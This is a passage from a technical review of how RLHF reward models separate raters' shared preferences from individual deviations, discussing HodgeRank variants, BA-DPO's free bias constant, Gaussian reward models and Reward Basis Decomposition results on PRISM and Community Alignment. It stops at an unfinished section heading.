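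Three raters' rewards might put response A ahead of response B by 2, 2 and −1. If the raters' deviations from the shared reward must average zero, the shared gap is 1 and the deviations are +1, +1 and −2. If as many raters as possible must have no deviation, the shared gap is 2 and the deviations are 0, 0 and −3. Both splits fit the votes equally well, so any method that reports a shared component needs a rule for choosing between them. Eldagla and colleagues, who tried their split on PRISM, use a squared penalty, which moves the shared gap toward the average when the penalty is light. Community Notes, the system in which users of X rate notes attached to posts, relies on a similar split.

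### A common ranking with a few exceptions

Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation*, assume that most raters agree. They build on HodgeRank, an older method that gives each item one score and fits the scores to people's comparisons by least squares. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Xu and colleagues trace such cycles to three sources: personal taste, a habit of clicking one side of the screen, and noise. When rater $k$ sees item $i$ on the left and item $j$ on the right, their model is

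$$v = (s_i + d_{ki}) - (s_j + d_{kj}) + \gamma_k + \text{noise}$$

where $v$ is +1 for a click on the left and −1 for a click on the right. The shared score $s_i$ and the deviation $d_{ki}$ belong to the item. The term $\gamma_k$ belongs to the side, and stays the same whatever the items are.

Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *From Social to Individuals*, added a Bradley–Terry version, in which the chance of a click on the left is the logistic function of the same sum without the noise. If two items differ in reward by 1, a rater with $\gamma_k = 2.2$ picks the better one 96 percent of the time when it is on the left, but only 23 percent when it is on the right.

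The votes can reveal a habit of favoring the left item even if every rater has it. The experiment places items left or right at random, and an item's score can't depend on where it appears, so any overall preference for the left must come from the raters. In one dataset of image comparisons, several raters had clicked left every time, including one who made 96 comparisons. Xu and colleagues found that the crowdsourcing platform selected the left button by default.

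The choice of noise model affects whether a rater who almost always clicks one side seems careless or seems to have unusual tastes. With least squares, nine of the ten image raters with the most distinctive estimated tastes clicked one side almost all the time. The linear model can predict +1 on every pair only by setting $\gamma_k$ to 1 and giving the rater a deviation that cancels the shared scores. The Bradley–Terry version needs only a large $\gamma_k$, which pushes the probability close to 1 whatever the items are. Xu and colleagues found that these raters no longer appeared to have unusual tastes under this version.

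The fitting procedure in the 2016 paper starts from the pooled ranking, with each rater's deviation from it and tendency to favor one side set to zero. It then allows individual raters to deviate, beginning with those who have made many comparisons and whose votes differ most from the pooled ranking. If the procedure ran to the end, every rater would have a separate ranking and the model would overfit, so the researchers stop it where it best predicts held-out comparisons.

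This improves prediction. In the 2018 paper, the Bradley–Terry version got 25.6 percent of held-out comparisons between colleges wrong, compared with 31.1 percent for HodgeRank. On comparisons of distorted versions of one image, the error rate fell from 18.7 to 7.1 percent. These gains come from $\gamma_k$ as well as from taste, so they don't measure how much raters' values differ.

A rater assigned a deviation of zero may still disagree with the common ranking. In the college data, 340 raters each made about 26 comparisons among 261 colleges. With least squares, the 2016 procedure gave only seven of them a distinct ranking. Others had large estimated deviations but too few comparisons for the procedure to distinguish those deviations from noise.

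### When deviations are not rare

The assumption that deviations are few prevents overfitting and also selects the shared component. Xu and colleagues penalise the size of each rater's deviation without squaring it. If the votes determine each rater's own reward precisely, the shared component with the smallest total penalty is a kind of median of the raters' rewards. For the three raters above, the shared gap is therefore 2, the majority's value.

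Suppose two camps are about equally large, and one prefers A by 2 while the other prefers B by 2. With 51 raters in the first camp and 49 in the second, a shared gap of +2 gives the smallest total and treats the 49 as exceptions. If two raters move from the first camp to the second, the shared gap becomes −2. With exactly 50 in each, every shared gap between −2 and +2 gives the same total, so the penalty doesn't determine the shared gap. In all three cases the model can still predict each rater's votes well, since it has a reward for each camp, but its shared component is no longer a standard that most raters hold.

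The simulated tests in the two papers don't cover this case. In the 2016 test, about 40 percent of the raters had personal deviations, and the model still cut prediction error by about a quarter. But the researchers drew those deviations at random around zero, so the deviations tended to cancel out and didn't form an opposing camp.

The shared component can also be wrong when the assumption is true. In one experiment, 94 volunteers saw pairs from a set of 30 photographs of faces and picked the older person in each pair. The common ranking put a 46-year-old above a 51-year-old. One rater whose ranking differed widely from the common one had these two people in the right order, while another rater's ranking ran largely against the common one. Only the recorded ages, not the size of the raters' deviations, show who was right about the pair. Xu and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration,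 so it doesn't show how often the majority is wrong.

### A bias toward one declared attribute

Bias-Adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), the method that Ferrara and colleagues tested on signed responses, puts a much tighter limit on the deviations. The developer first declares an attribute that a program can read from the response, such as a woman's name in the signature or the presence of formatting. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Raters may differ only in how much they favour that attribute:

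$$P_k(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(s(x,y_1) + \theta_k\, g(x,y_1) - s(x,y_2) - \theta_k\, g(x,y_2)\big)$$

The deviation $d_k$ is now $\theta_k\,g$, where $\theta_k$ is a single number for each rater and $g$ is a known function. If both responses have the attribute, or neither does, the bias cancels and the vote depends only on $s$.

As in ordinary DPO, the implied reward of a response is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are its probabilities under the policy and the reference model, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference (the $\tau$ of the RLHF objective). The loss for one vote is

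$$-\log\sigma\big(u + \theta_k\,\Delta g\big)$$

Here $u$ is the implied reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and $\Delta g$ is the difference in the attribute, which can be 1, 0 or −1. If all biases are 0, this is the ordinary DPO loss. After training, the developer discards the biases and keeps the policy.

The bias term changes how much each vote moves the policy. At the start of training, when $u = 0$, ordinary DPO gives every vote a weight of 0.5. Suppose the attribute is length and a rater has a bias of 1.5 toward long responses. That rater's vote for a longer response gets a weight of 0.18, because the bias already accounts for much of that vote, while their vote for a shorter response gets 0.82.

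### The average that votes leave free

Ferrara and colleagues prove what the votes determine in this model. Link two raters if they judged the same pair and only one response in it had the attribute. Assume that such links connect all the raters, directly or through others. Then the best-fitting solutions are a family, with one member for every number $c$:

$$s \to s + c\,g, \qquad \theta_k \to \theta_k - c \ \text{ for every rater } k$$

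The votes can determine the differences between raters' biases but not their average. As with any comparisons, adding the same amount to the rewards of both responses in a pair also leaves the predicted votes unchanged.

The first part of the result follows from a single pair that two raters both judged. The reward gap is the same for both, so any difference in their log-odds of choosing the response with the attribute must be a difference in bias. This extends to two raters who never judged the same pair if a chain of other raters connects them, where each rater in the chain judged a pair in common with the next. The second part follows by substitution, because the $c$ added to the reward gap is subtracted from the bias, which leaves the log-odds unchanged.

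For example, let a long and a short response be equally good in every other way. One rater picks the long response 82 percent of the time and another picks it 62 percent of the time. Their log-odds are 1.5 and 0.5, and at least three accounts explain them:

| Reward that length deserves | First rater's bias | Second rater's bias | Votes for the long response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 82% and 62% |
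| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 82% and 62% |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 82% and 62% |

In the first row, both raters overrate length. In the second, the first rater overrates it and the second underrates it, and in the third, both underrate it. The first rater's bias is 1 higher than the second's in every row. A million more votes from these two people would measure that difference more precisely, but wouldn't show which row is correct. Recruiting more raters wouldn't help either, because moving from one row to another shifts every rater's bias by the same amount.

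A habit of clicking left doesn't have this problem, because the researcher knows that being on the left doesn't make a response better. But the researcher doesn't know in advance whether or how much the reward should depend on length.

MultiPref has plenty of the links between raters that the theorem requires, but PRISM has almost none, so on PRISM the theorem doesn't fix even the differences between raters' biases. A reward model could still estimate those differences, but only under the assumption that what it learned about quality on one person's prompts carries over to another's.

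### From a free constant to a policy

The choice of $c$ affects what the chatbot writes. Moving $c$ from the biases into the reward multiplies the policy's odds of producing a response, rather than the same response without the attribute, by

$$e^{c/\beta}$$

With $c = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the reference model is equally likely to write the long and the short version, the optimal policy from the first row of the table still writes each half the time. The policy from the second row is optimal for the same votes, but it writes the long version 99.995 percent of the time.

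This factor applies to a policy that has fully optimised its reward, and real training can stop well short of that. In the experiment with signed responses, $\beta$ was 0.1 and the simulated raters' average bias toward women's names was about 1. After 1,000 training steps, ordinary DPO had raised the small model's odds of signing with a woman's name from even to about 27 to 1. The shift is in the predicted direction, but its size depends on how long training lasts as well as on $c$.

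### Three ways to choose the constant

Ferrara and colleagues call a rule for choosing $c$ an *anchor*. Their default is to keep the reference model's rate of producing the attribute. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference and all biases at 0. The votes determine only the sum of the policy's lean toward the attribute and the raters' average bias, so a change in either can produce the required sum. In the main experiments, most of it came from the bias, because the researchers let the bias parameters learn much faster than the policy. In a calibration test with a higher learning rate for the policy, the policy moved ahead of the bias term. The default therefore depends on training settings as well as on the loss. It also keeps any lean the reference model already has.

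A developer can instead set a target rate $t$. If the current policy produces the attribute at rate $p$, the required shift is

$$c = \beta\left(\log\frac{t}{1-t} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The larger reference model signed with a woman's name with probability 0.465, so reaching one half takes a shift of only 0.014. After ordinary DPO the probability was 0.967, and bringing it down to one half takes a shift of −0.34. A target makes sense for names because an even split is a plausible idea of fairness, but there is no obvious target for how often an answer should be long.

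Ferrara and colleagues tested a target on a policy that ordinary DPO had already biased. They trained it further on its own answers with the names swapped, using no raters. The exact shift from the formula was too small, giving a probability of 0.74 for women's names when the target was 0.5, so they calibrated the shift on one training run. The average probability across three runs was then 0.50 for women's names and 0.47 for names common among Black people. But in one of these runs, 69 percent of the signatures the model wrote still had a Black woman's name, because the sampling settings favour the few most probable names.

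The remaining option is to include a rater whom the developer knows to be unbiased. Setting that person's $\theta_k$ to 0 determines everyone else's bias, since the votes already determine the differences between raters' biases. In the example, if the second rater is unbiased, length deserves 0.5 and the first rater's bias is 1. If the first rater is unbiased, length deserves 1.5 and the second rater's bias is −1. Ferrara and colleagues suggest using a small set of judgments from unbiased raters, but they haven't tested this.

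This anchor comes closest to the idea of a careful rater, but it would need many votes. Suppose the second rater is unbiased and judges 100 pairs in which the responses differ only in length. The standard error of the estimated log-odds is about 0.2, and with $\beta = 0.1$ an error of that size changes the optimal policy's odds by a factor of about seven. The developer also needs a reason from outside the votes to trust this rater. Neither agreement nor disagreement with the other raters is evidence that this rater is unbiased, since raters who agree may share a bias.

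### Removing a bias that researchers planted

To measure how much bias BA-DPO removes, Ferrara and colleagues needed raters whose biases they knew. They took 7,177 pairs of responses, added signatures to most of them, and simulated four votes on each pair from a pool of sixty raters. The names in the signatures indicated both gender and race. The raters had an average bias of about 1 toward women's names and about 1 toward names common among Black people. On race, a third of the raters leaned the other way on average.

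The table gives the probability that each policy signs with a name of the given kind, with one bias parameter per attribute shared by all raters. The smaller model has 0.5 billion parameters and the larger has 8 billion.

| Model and name | Reference | DPO | BA-DPO | Shift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, woman's name | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 89% |
| Smaller, Black person's name | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 81% |
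| Larger, woman's name | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 95% |
| Larger, Black person's name | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 93% |

A separate reward model scored the answers with signatures removed and rated BA-DPO's about as highly as DPO's. The test favoured BA-DPO because the simulated raters followed its formula and the reference model started close to balanced.

None of the results in the table required knowing who cast each vote. A version with a common bias plus a separate deviation for each rater produced nearly the same policies, usually within 0.01. The policy isn't given the rater's identity, so only the average bias can affect it. The deviations did correlate at 0.95 or above with the biases the researchers had planted, and on the race-coded names they raised the small model's accuracy at predicting individual votes from 65 to 75 percent.

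Methods built around disagreement did badly here. EM-DPO, the mixture of rater types, placed 54 to 58 of the sixty raters in one type and left the probability of a woman's name at 0.92. A mixture separates people who vote differently, so it cannot detect a bias that nearly everyone has. Conditioning on the rater can even make a shared bias harder to learn. If each rater has a free bias parameter and there is no common one, only that rater's votes update each parameter, and the average moves slowly. On MultiPref, with length as the attribute, the average reached only 61 percent of the level a common parameter reached.

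The developer also has to know which attributes to declare. In one run, Ferrara and colleagues declared gender but not race. The small model still signed with a Black person's name with probability 0.99, and BA-DPO removed only 28 percent of the shift toward women's names. The policy had concentrated on names that signalled both attributes, so the undeclared bias toward Black people's names also shifted it toward women's names.

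### Length in MultiPref

The true biases of real raters are unknown. Ferrara and colleagues used MultiPref and counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Ordinary DPO lengthened the small model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens (words or parts of words). BA-DPO reduced this to 341 tokens with one common bias, or 335 with a deviation for each rater. Across both model sizes, BA-DPO removed 45 to 51 percent of the lengthening.

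Half may be too little or too much. To judge this, the researchers compared how well each policy's implied reward predicted held-out votes on pairs that differed in length and on pairs that didn't. The small DPO policy was 13 percentage points more accurate on the pairs that differed. With BA-DPO the gap was 2 points or less. R-DPO, which adds a fixed length penalty to the loss, removed 77 percent of the lengthening, but it was 4 points less accurate on the pairs that differed. Ferrara and colleagues interpret this as a bias against length.

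However, a gap of zero doesn't show that a policy gives length the right reward. If length deserved an extra unit of reward and the raters had no average bias, a correct policy would predict their votes especially well on pairs that differ in length. It would therefore have a positive gap and look biased by this measure. The votes can't distinguish the reward that length deserves from the raters' average bias toward it, and neither can the gap, because it depends only on the policy and the votes.

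The quality scores are also inconclusive. On the larger model, the reward model used as the judge tended to give higher scores to methods with longer answers. It gave BA-DPO 6.1 and DPO 6.5, but we can't tell whether the lower score reflects worse answers or just shorter ones.

### Average reward and disagreement

Comparisons also leave something free when a model describes raters' disagreement without recording who voted. A *Gaussian reward model* gives each response an average reward $m$ and a standard deviation $q$, which is larger when people disagree more about that response. The probability of preferring the first of two responses is

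$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{q_1^2 + q_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve much like the logistic. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that votes can't identify both quantities. Comparisons always leave a constant free, and here multiplying all the averages and standard deviations by the same positive number changes nothing either. If two responses differ by 1 on average and both have a standard deviation of 1, 76 percent of votes favour the better one. If they differ by 10 and both have a standard deviation of 10, the figure is again 76 percent. The votes are consistent with a small difference that people mostly agree about and with a large one that they disagree about strongly.

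Fang and colleagues resolve this with two anchors of a different kind, labels on single responses. These record whether a response clears a lower threshold, such as "acceptable", and a higher one, such as "good". If the thresholds are at 0 and 2, and a response clears the lower one with probability 84 percent and the higher one with probability 16 percent, its average is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the probabilities are 69 and 31 percent, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. The two probabilities are enough to determine both the average and the standard deviation, whereas a comparison never places either response on an absolute scale.

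Fang and colleagues took the labels from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges. With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, the Gaussian model's accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench was 73.2 percent without anchors and 78.4 to 82.1 percent with them, depending on the source of the labels. Some of that gain may come from the stronger models' information about good answers rather than from making the variance identifiable. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the version with labels from the smaller of the two language-model judges scored 58.2 percent, slightly below the 59.3 percent of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The labels also tie the reward to the labelling model's standard for "acceptable" and "good", so any bias in that standard enters the average reward.

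## Do rater-specific terms predict the choices of real people?

However a developer splits raters' rewards into a shared part and rater-specific deviations, the deviations should help predict what each rater will choose next. If they don't, either the raters rarely differ on the pairs they see or the model hasn't learned how they differ. Deviations usually help in simulations, where researchers build in the differences. The evidence from real people is weaker, and much of it comes from comparisons that can't show whether predictions improved because the model captured individual taste or because it was trained better.

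### Removing or swapping a rater's deviation

Most studies compare a rater-conditioned model with a separately trained pooled model. The conditioned model may also have more parameters, a different loss or more careful tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using rater identity. A stricter test keeps one trained model and changes only the deviation. The researcher scores a rater's held-out comparisons three times: with the rater's own deviation, with every deviation set to zero, and with the deviation of another random rater.

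Setting the rater-specific deviations to zero, called a *shared-only control*, measures how much they add to accuracy. Swapping in another rater's deviation tests whether that gain is specific to the rater. Suppose accuracy is 66 percent without deviations and 70 percent with each rater's own. If another rater's deviation also gives 70 percent, the deviations have captured something common to everyone that the shared component missed. If it gives 62 percent, they are specific to the rater. The held-out comparisons should use prompts that were not in training, because otherwise a model can do well by remembering which response won.

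A deviation changes accuracy only when it reverses the model's ranking of two responses. If the deviations reverse the ranking on a fraction $f$ of held-out pairs, and the full model is right on a fraction $q$ of those pairs, then the shared component alone is right on $1-q$ of them. Accuracy therefore changes by

$$f\,(2q-1)$$

Deviations that reverse 10 percent of pairs and are right on 60 percent of those pairs add 2 percentage points to accuracy. If they reverse only 1 percent of pairs, they add 0.2 points, which is hard to detect.

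### Reward Basis Decomposition on real raters

Eldagla and colleagues ran both controls on their signed low-rank model, which they call *Reward Basis Decomposition* (RBD). Training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{u}\sum_{\Delta\in D_u}\log\sigma\big(\Delta^{\top}V(\bar w+\delta_u)\big)+\lambda_{\text{pop}}\|V\bar w\|^2+\frac{\lambda_\delta}{N}\sum_{u}\|V\delta_u\|^2$$

where $\Delta$ is the chosen response's embedding minus the rejected one's, $D_u$ is the set of rater $u$'s comparisons, $|D|$ is the total number of comparisons and $N$ is the number of raters. The first penalty limits the size of the *shared direction* $V\bar w$, which scores responses in the same way for everyone. The second limits the deviations.

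Their main test used 200 raters from the English part of Community Alignment, sampled from those with at least 50 usable pairs. The median rater had 225 pairs but may have made fewer separate judgments, because one choice among four responses can yield three pairs. The embeddings came from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an existing reward model that the researchers left unchanged. Its original output layer served as a baseline, called the *base reward model*. They held out 20 percent of conversation turns for tuning and another 20 percent, about 9,000 pairs, for testing.

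The base reward model predicted 64.0 percent of the held-out choices, and RBD predicted 3.0 points more. Setting every deviation to zero lowered accuracy by 0.07 percentage points (standard deviation across runs 0.19), or about six of the 9,000 pairs. Swapping in another rater's direction also made almost no difference. The whole gain over the base reward model therefore came from the shared direction.

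Heavy shrinkage could have produced this result by suppressing real differences. Tuning selected $\lambda_\delta = 10$, the largest value in the grid, although the settings it compared differed by only about 0.1 points. Eldagla and colleagues therefore varied the penalty from 0 to 16. The deviations made no detectable difference at any value, including zero, which applies no shrinkage. They also made no detectable difference among the 141 raters with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250, so a shortage of data per rater is not an obvious explanation.

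LoRe did worse on the same data. It fitted 99.5 percent of its training choices but predicted about 61 percent of held-out ones, 3.2 points below the base reward model. RBD fitted 72.5 percent of its training choices and predicted about 67 percent of held-out ones. LoRe had memorised its training pairs, and the problem got worse as directions were added. With a single direction, it came within half a point of the base reward model.

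The deviations also showed no benefit on PRISM, in a test with 1,029 raters. This result is less informative because PRISM has roughly a tenth as much data per person and its responses express a narrow range of values.

### What the shared direction has in common

The shared direction reflects preferences that many of these raters hold. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 Community Alignment raters into two halves and fitted a shared direction to each. The first half's direction predicted 67.0 percent of the second half's choices, compared with 67.2 percent for the second half's own direction. Length doesn't explain the result, since always picking the response with more words would have been right only 50.8 percent of the time.

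The shared direction did not transfer well between datasets. A direction fitted to PRISM predicted 59.8 percent of choices in Community Alignment, compared with 63.6 percent for the base reward model and 70.5 percent for a direction fitted to Community Alignment itself. These figures come from a single split and a separate fit, so they differ a little from the main results. "Shared" here means shared by one dataset's raters when judging that dataset's responses, which is a narrower claim than that people in general would accept the direction as a standard.

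It is also hard to tell which qualities the shared direction rewards. The researchers asked a language model to write pairs of responses that differed in one named quality, such as confidence or fluency, and used the average difference in embeddings as the direction for that quality. The shared direction pointed slightly toward confidence, helpfulness and fluency, with no cosine above 0.08. The quality directions also depended on which language model wrote the examples. For repetition, two models gave partly opposite directions.

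### Adapting to new raters

LoRe and PReF are meant to fit a new person from a few choices. To test whether RBD can do this, Eldagla and colleagues trained the model on 140 raters, froze $V$ and $\bar w$, and fitted a deviation for each of 60 new raters. The base reward model predicted 63.8 percent of the new raters' choices.

| Pairs from each new rater | Shared direction only | With fitted deviation | Change in points |
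|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The shared direction beat the base reward model by 2.9 points on people it had not been trained on, about as much as on known raters. Adaptation never improved on the shared direction. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the losses at five and ten pairs to fitting noise. But there were only three runs, and the drop at five pairs was no larger than its spread, so the table is better evidence that adaptation didn't help than that it did harm.

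### Recovering differences that researchers planted

A null result could mean that raters have no individual tastes or that the estimator can't detect them. Eldagla and colleagues therefore also tested RBD on their 60 simulated raters, each of whom liked a few of ten concepts and disliked a few others. All the raters judged responses from one pool of 1,200. If each had judged only responses written for them, a model could have succeeded by detecting whom a response was written for, without learning anyone's tastes.

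The raters made 14,400 comparisons, or 240 each on average, close to the number in the real data. Raters disagreed about which response was better on 37 percent of the distinct pairs. In one split, a single direction for everyone predicted 52.2 percent of held-out choices, while each rater's own direction predicted 91.1 percent. Averaged over four runs, a rater's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another rater's. On PRISM and Community Alignment, this difference was about zero.

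Even in this favourable case, only about half of the simulated raters had a direction fitted by RBD that was closer to their own planted direction than to any other rater's. A model can predict raters' choices well without recovering their exact preferences.

In a second control, the researchers removed any existing preference along one direction in PRISM's real embeddings, then added an artificial preference for one group of raters and its opposite for another. With 15 pairs per rater, held-out accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. In a related comparison, a rater's own direction scored 88 percent, compared with 57 percent for a single direction shared by all raters. Fifteen pairs per rater are therefore enough to detect a strong difference between raters.

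These planted differences were much easier to find than real ones are likely to be. The simulated raters always chose consistently, and the researchers dropped pairs on which a rater was nearly indifferent. In the altered PRISM data, the weakest signal they added was half the length of a typical difference between two responses' embeddings. If such a difference were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, its component along each one would be about a sixty-fourth of its length, and the planted signal would be about 32 times as large as that component. The controls show that RBD can find strong, consistent tastes that its embeddings represent, but not how weak a taste it could detect.

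### A formatting fault in LoRe's code

The null result conflicts with LoRe's published gain of ten points over pooling on PRISM. While rerunning LoRe's released code, Eldagla and colleagues found a bug that stored the chosen response as plain text and the rejected one as a list. The rejected response therefore reached the model inside brackets and quotation marks, as in `['Paris is the capital.']`.

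A model could therefore pick the right response by detecting brackets, without learning anything about quality or the rater. Testing on held-out data didn't expose the problem, because the held-out pairs had the same brackets. The formatting difference also made all of LoRe's directions converge on the one that detected it. After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way and discarded 151 turns that had no rejected response, accuracy fell from about 98 percent to about 59 percent. They don't name the dataset for these two figures, but 59 percent is also the base reward model's accuracy on PRISM.

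They found a second fault in the baseline. The code was supposed to load the base reward model's output layer, but it loaded the network without that layer and used a column from an internal layer instead. As a result, LoRe was compared against a more or less arbitrary direction, and the optional penalty meant to keep LoRe close to the base reward model pulled it toward the wrong target.

Eldagla and colleagues attribute LoRe's inflated published accuracy to the preprocessing fault, citing private correspondence with its authors. But the faulty code gave 98 percent and the published figure was 71, so the original runs must have differed from the reruns in some other way too. Still, in the experiments with variational reward factorization (VRF), LoRe was also no more accurate than a pooled model on PRISM. Eldagla and colleagues didn't rerun LoRe's tests on Reddit summaries, so the modest gains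 there stand for now.

### Gains in other studies

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) report much larger benefits, but none of their raters were individual people. Their model has the same form as LoRe and PReF. They built simulated raters who either liked or disliked each of 13 features, such as a response's length or number of adverbs, giving 8,192 possible raters. After ten choices from each of 500 new raters, the model predicted about 70 percent of their choices. Two large language models given the same ten choices in their prompts did no better than chance.

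A second test by Barreto and colleagues came closer to real preferences. They used eight or ten existing reward models as stand-ins for raters, held out one at a time, and adapted their model to it using 50 of its choices. Their model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. But each stand-in already averaged many people's preferences. They also kept only the examples on which at least three stand-ins disagreed with the majority, which favours a model that can represent disagreement, so the size of the gain doesn't carry over to ordinary data.

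In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, VRF predicted real people's choices in PRISM more accurately than a pooled model, by 1.7 points averaged over known and new raters. The pooled model was trained separately and with a different loss, so this lead doesn't isolate the effect of the rater-specific terms. With the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, VRF's accuracy fell from 61.8 to 58.2 percent, below the pooled model's 60.1, even though VRF still used rater identity. That 3.6-point drop is larger than VRF's original lead. Giving every rater the same average weights in the trained model would show how much of the lead comes from personalization.

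The best evidence that identity helps comes from ratings of single texts. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, combined five datasets in which 2,614 people in the United States had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment or safety. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict each person's rating from the text alone, from the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus an arbitrary ID number for the rater.

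For known raters judging new texts, demographics improved predictions a little and the identifying number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the number made no substantial difference. For new raters, neither helped. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics mainly improved predictions for raters whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, so that the traits identified them individually. There was no consistent gain for raters with common profiles.

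A model given the rater's identity can learn how high that person tends to score. This offset has no effect on comparisons, so these results don't contradict the null result from RBD. Such offsets also produced most of the gain when Raj corrected PRISM scores. Orlikowski and colleagues compared their models with a separately trained text-only model, and this comparison doesn't separate a rater's scoring habits from their opinions about particular texts.

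| Test | Raters | Labels per rater | Comparison | Gain from rater information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBD on Community Alignment | 200 real people | Median 225 pairs | Same model with deviations at zero | None detected |
| Reward features | Simulated raters, and reward models as stand-ins | 10 to 50 from each new rater | Pooled model, or the same with its last layer refitted | Large when tastes conflict |
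| VRF on PRISM | Real people | About 6 conversations | Separate pooled model | 1.7 points |
| Identifying number with each text | 2,614 real people | About 41 to 50 ratings, or 350 for safety | Separate text-only model | Clear for known raters, none for new ones |

The first test is the only one with a shared-only control and the only one that found no gain. One study can't establish that the gains the other tests found on real people would disappear under the same control, but it shows why the control is needed.

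### Benchmarks of individual preference

Some benchmarks score reward models on individual people's preferences. Raj cites one by Ma and colleagues (2026), on which leading reward models reached at most 75.9 percent accuracy, and takes this as a sign that a single reward serves individuals badly. The figure alone can't establish that, because the best possible score depends on how consistently people choose. If people would repeat their own choices only 80 percent of the time, 75.9 percent would be close to that limit. At 95 percent, models could improve much more, though some of the improvement might come from learning more about the responses rather than the rater.

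Raj also cites Rezk and colleagues (2025), who tested whether more accurate reward models lead to more accurate policies on Pref-LaMP, a benchmark of personal preferences. The rank correlation between the two accuracies (Kendall's τ) ranged from 0.08 to 0.31. Leaving ties aside, the more accurate of two reward models therefore has the more accurate policy only 54 to 66 percent of the time. A gain of one or two points in predicting choices may thus do little to improve what a chatbot writes to each person.

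### Differences the null result could have missed

Raters may differ in ways that pairwise accuracy can't register. Barreto and colleagues describe the benefit of knowing the rater as a game in which a player has to guess which of two responses someone will prefer. If $p$ is a rater's chance of choosing the first response, the most that knowing the rater can add to the player's success rate is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(p,\,1-p)\big]-\max\big(\mathbb{E}[p],\,1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)$$

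where the averages are over raters. Suppose 70 percent of raters choose response A four times in five, and the rest choose it three times in five. The best guess is A for everyone, so knowing the rater adds nothing, although the two groups hold the preference with different strength. If the second group chose A only one time in five, the success rate would rise from 62 to 80 percent. The null result therefore limits how often Community Alignment raters predictably want opposite things, but not how much their preferences vary in strength.

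The embeddings may also have lost the relevant information. Eldagla and colleagues took them from a reward model that others had trained without distinguishing between raters. In simulations by Barreto and colleagues, refitting the last layer of such a model to each rater worked no better than leaving it unchanged, while training the whole network with the raters' identities raised accuracy to about 70 percent. If training on pooled choices had discarded the features on which people disagree, RBD could not have learned how raters differ. The planted differences can't rule this out, because the researchers built them from the embeddings.

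The survey that preceded Community Alignment gives some reason to expect real differences between people. Zhang, Milli and colleagues showed each participant 20 everyday prompts with responses written to express opposing values, such as religious or secular ones. They averaged each person's choices into a score between 0 and 1 on each of two dimensions of values. Most people scored near the middle in all five countries, but a substantial share fell clearly toward each combination of extremes. Part of that spread must be chance, because each score rests on roughly seven choices. If people had picked at random among the written responses, their scores would still have varied with a standard deviation of about 0.15.

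These differences are less likely to appear in ordinary preference data. When a language model wrote four responses to a survey prompt in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 percent of the time. Asking for responses with diverse values, the method used to build Community Alignment, raised this to 60 percent. A lack of variety in the responses is therefore a better explanation for the null result on PRISM than for the one on Community Alignment. But many prompts in Community Alignment have nothing to do with values, and Eldagla and colleagues kept only the English data, which left out most of the differences between countries.

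The number of raters may matter too. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between a model's training error and its error on the whole population. With a fixed number of raters, the bound doesn't shrink to zero however many labels each one gives, because the sample may lack people with certain tastes. In the adaptation test, the model learned its directions from 140 raters, who may not have included anyone like some of the 60 newcomers. A newcomer's deviation can only combine those directions.

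Eldagla and colleagues accept that weaker or differently encoded preferences may exist, and they limit their conclusion to what RBD can recover from these data and embeddings. Within those limits, the finding is still evidence against any developer's expectation that a few dozen votes per person will reveal that person's reward.

Setting the deviations to zero after training does not show whether including them during training improved the shared direction. On Community Alignment, a single direction fitted by logistic regression predicted 64.9 percent of held-out choices, compared with 70.5 percent for RBD's shared direction. On PRISM, the figures were 57.6 and 63.3 percent. The deviations might have absorbed individual quirks, leaving a cleaner estimate of the shared direction. But a better choice of penalty is the more likely cause of the improvement, because tuning kept the deviations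 small and a direction with 4,096 numbers easily overfits. Training RBD with the deviations fixed at zero from the start, and the same penalty on the shared direction, would separate the two explanations.

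## Is the shared part closer to what a careful rater would endorse?

The shared direction that Eldagla and colleagues fitted to Community Alignment helped predict new raters' choices, but a reward can predict votes well without favouring better answers. Suppose 70 percent of raters prefer a confident answer with the wrong dose of a medicine to an answer with the right dose. A reward that ranks the wrong dose higher predicts 70 percent of the votes correctly, while the reward a pharmacist would endorse predicts 30 percent.

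Researchers need evidence beyond additional votes to test whether a shared component matches careful judgment. They could compare it with experts' labels, verifiable facts, or the same raters' choices after more time and information. Asking the same raters again comes closest to the definition of a careful rater because it changes how much care they take but not whose values are measured. Expert labels are easier to collect, but experts may differ from crowd workers in background and taste.

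### What raters are there to do

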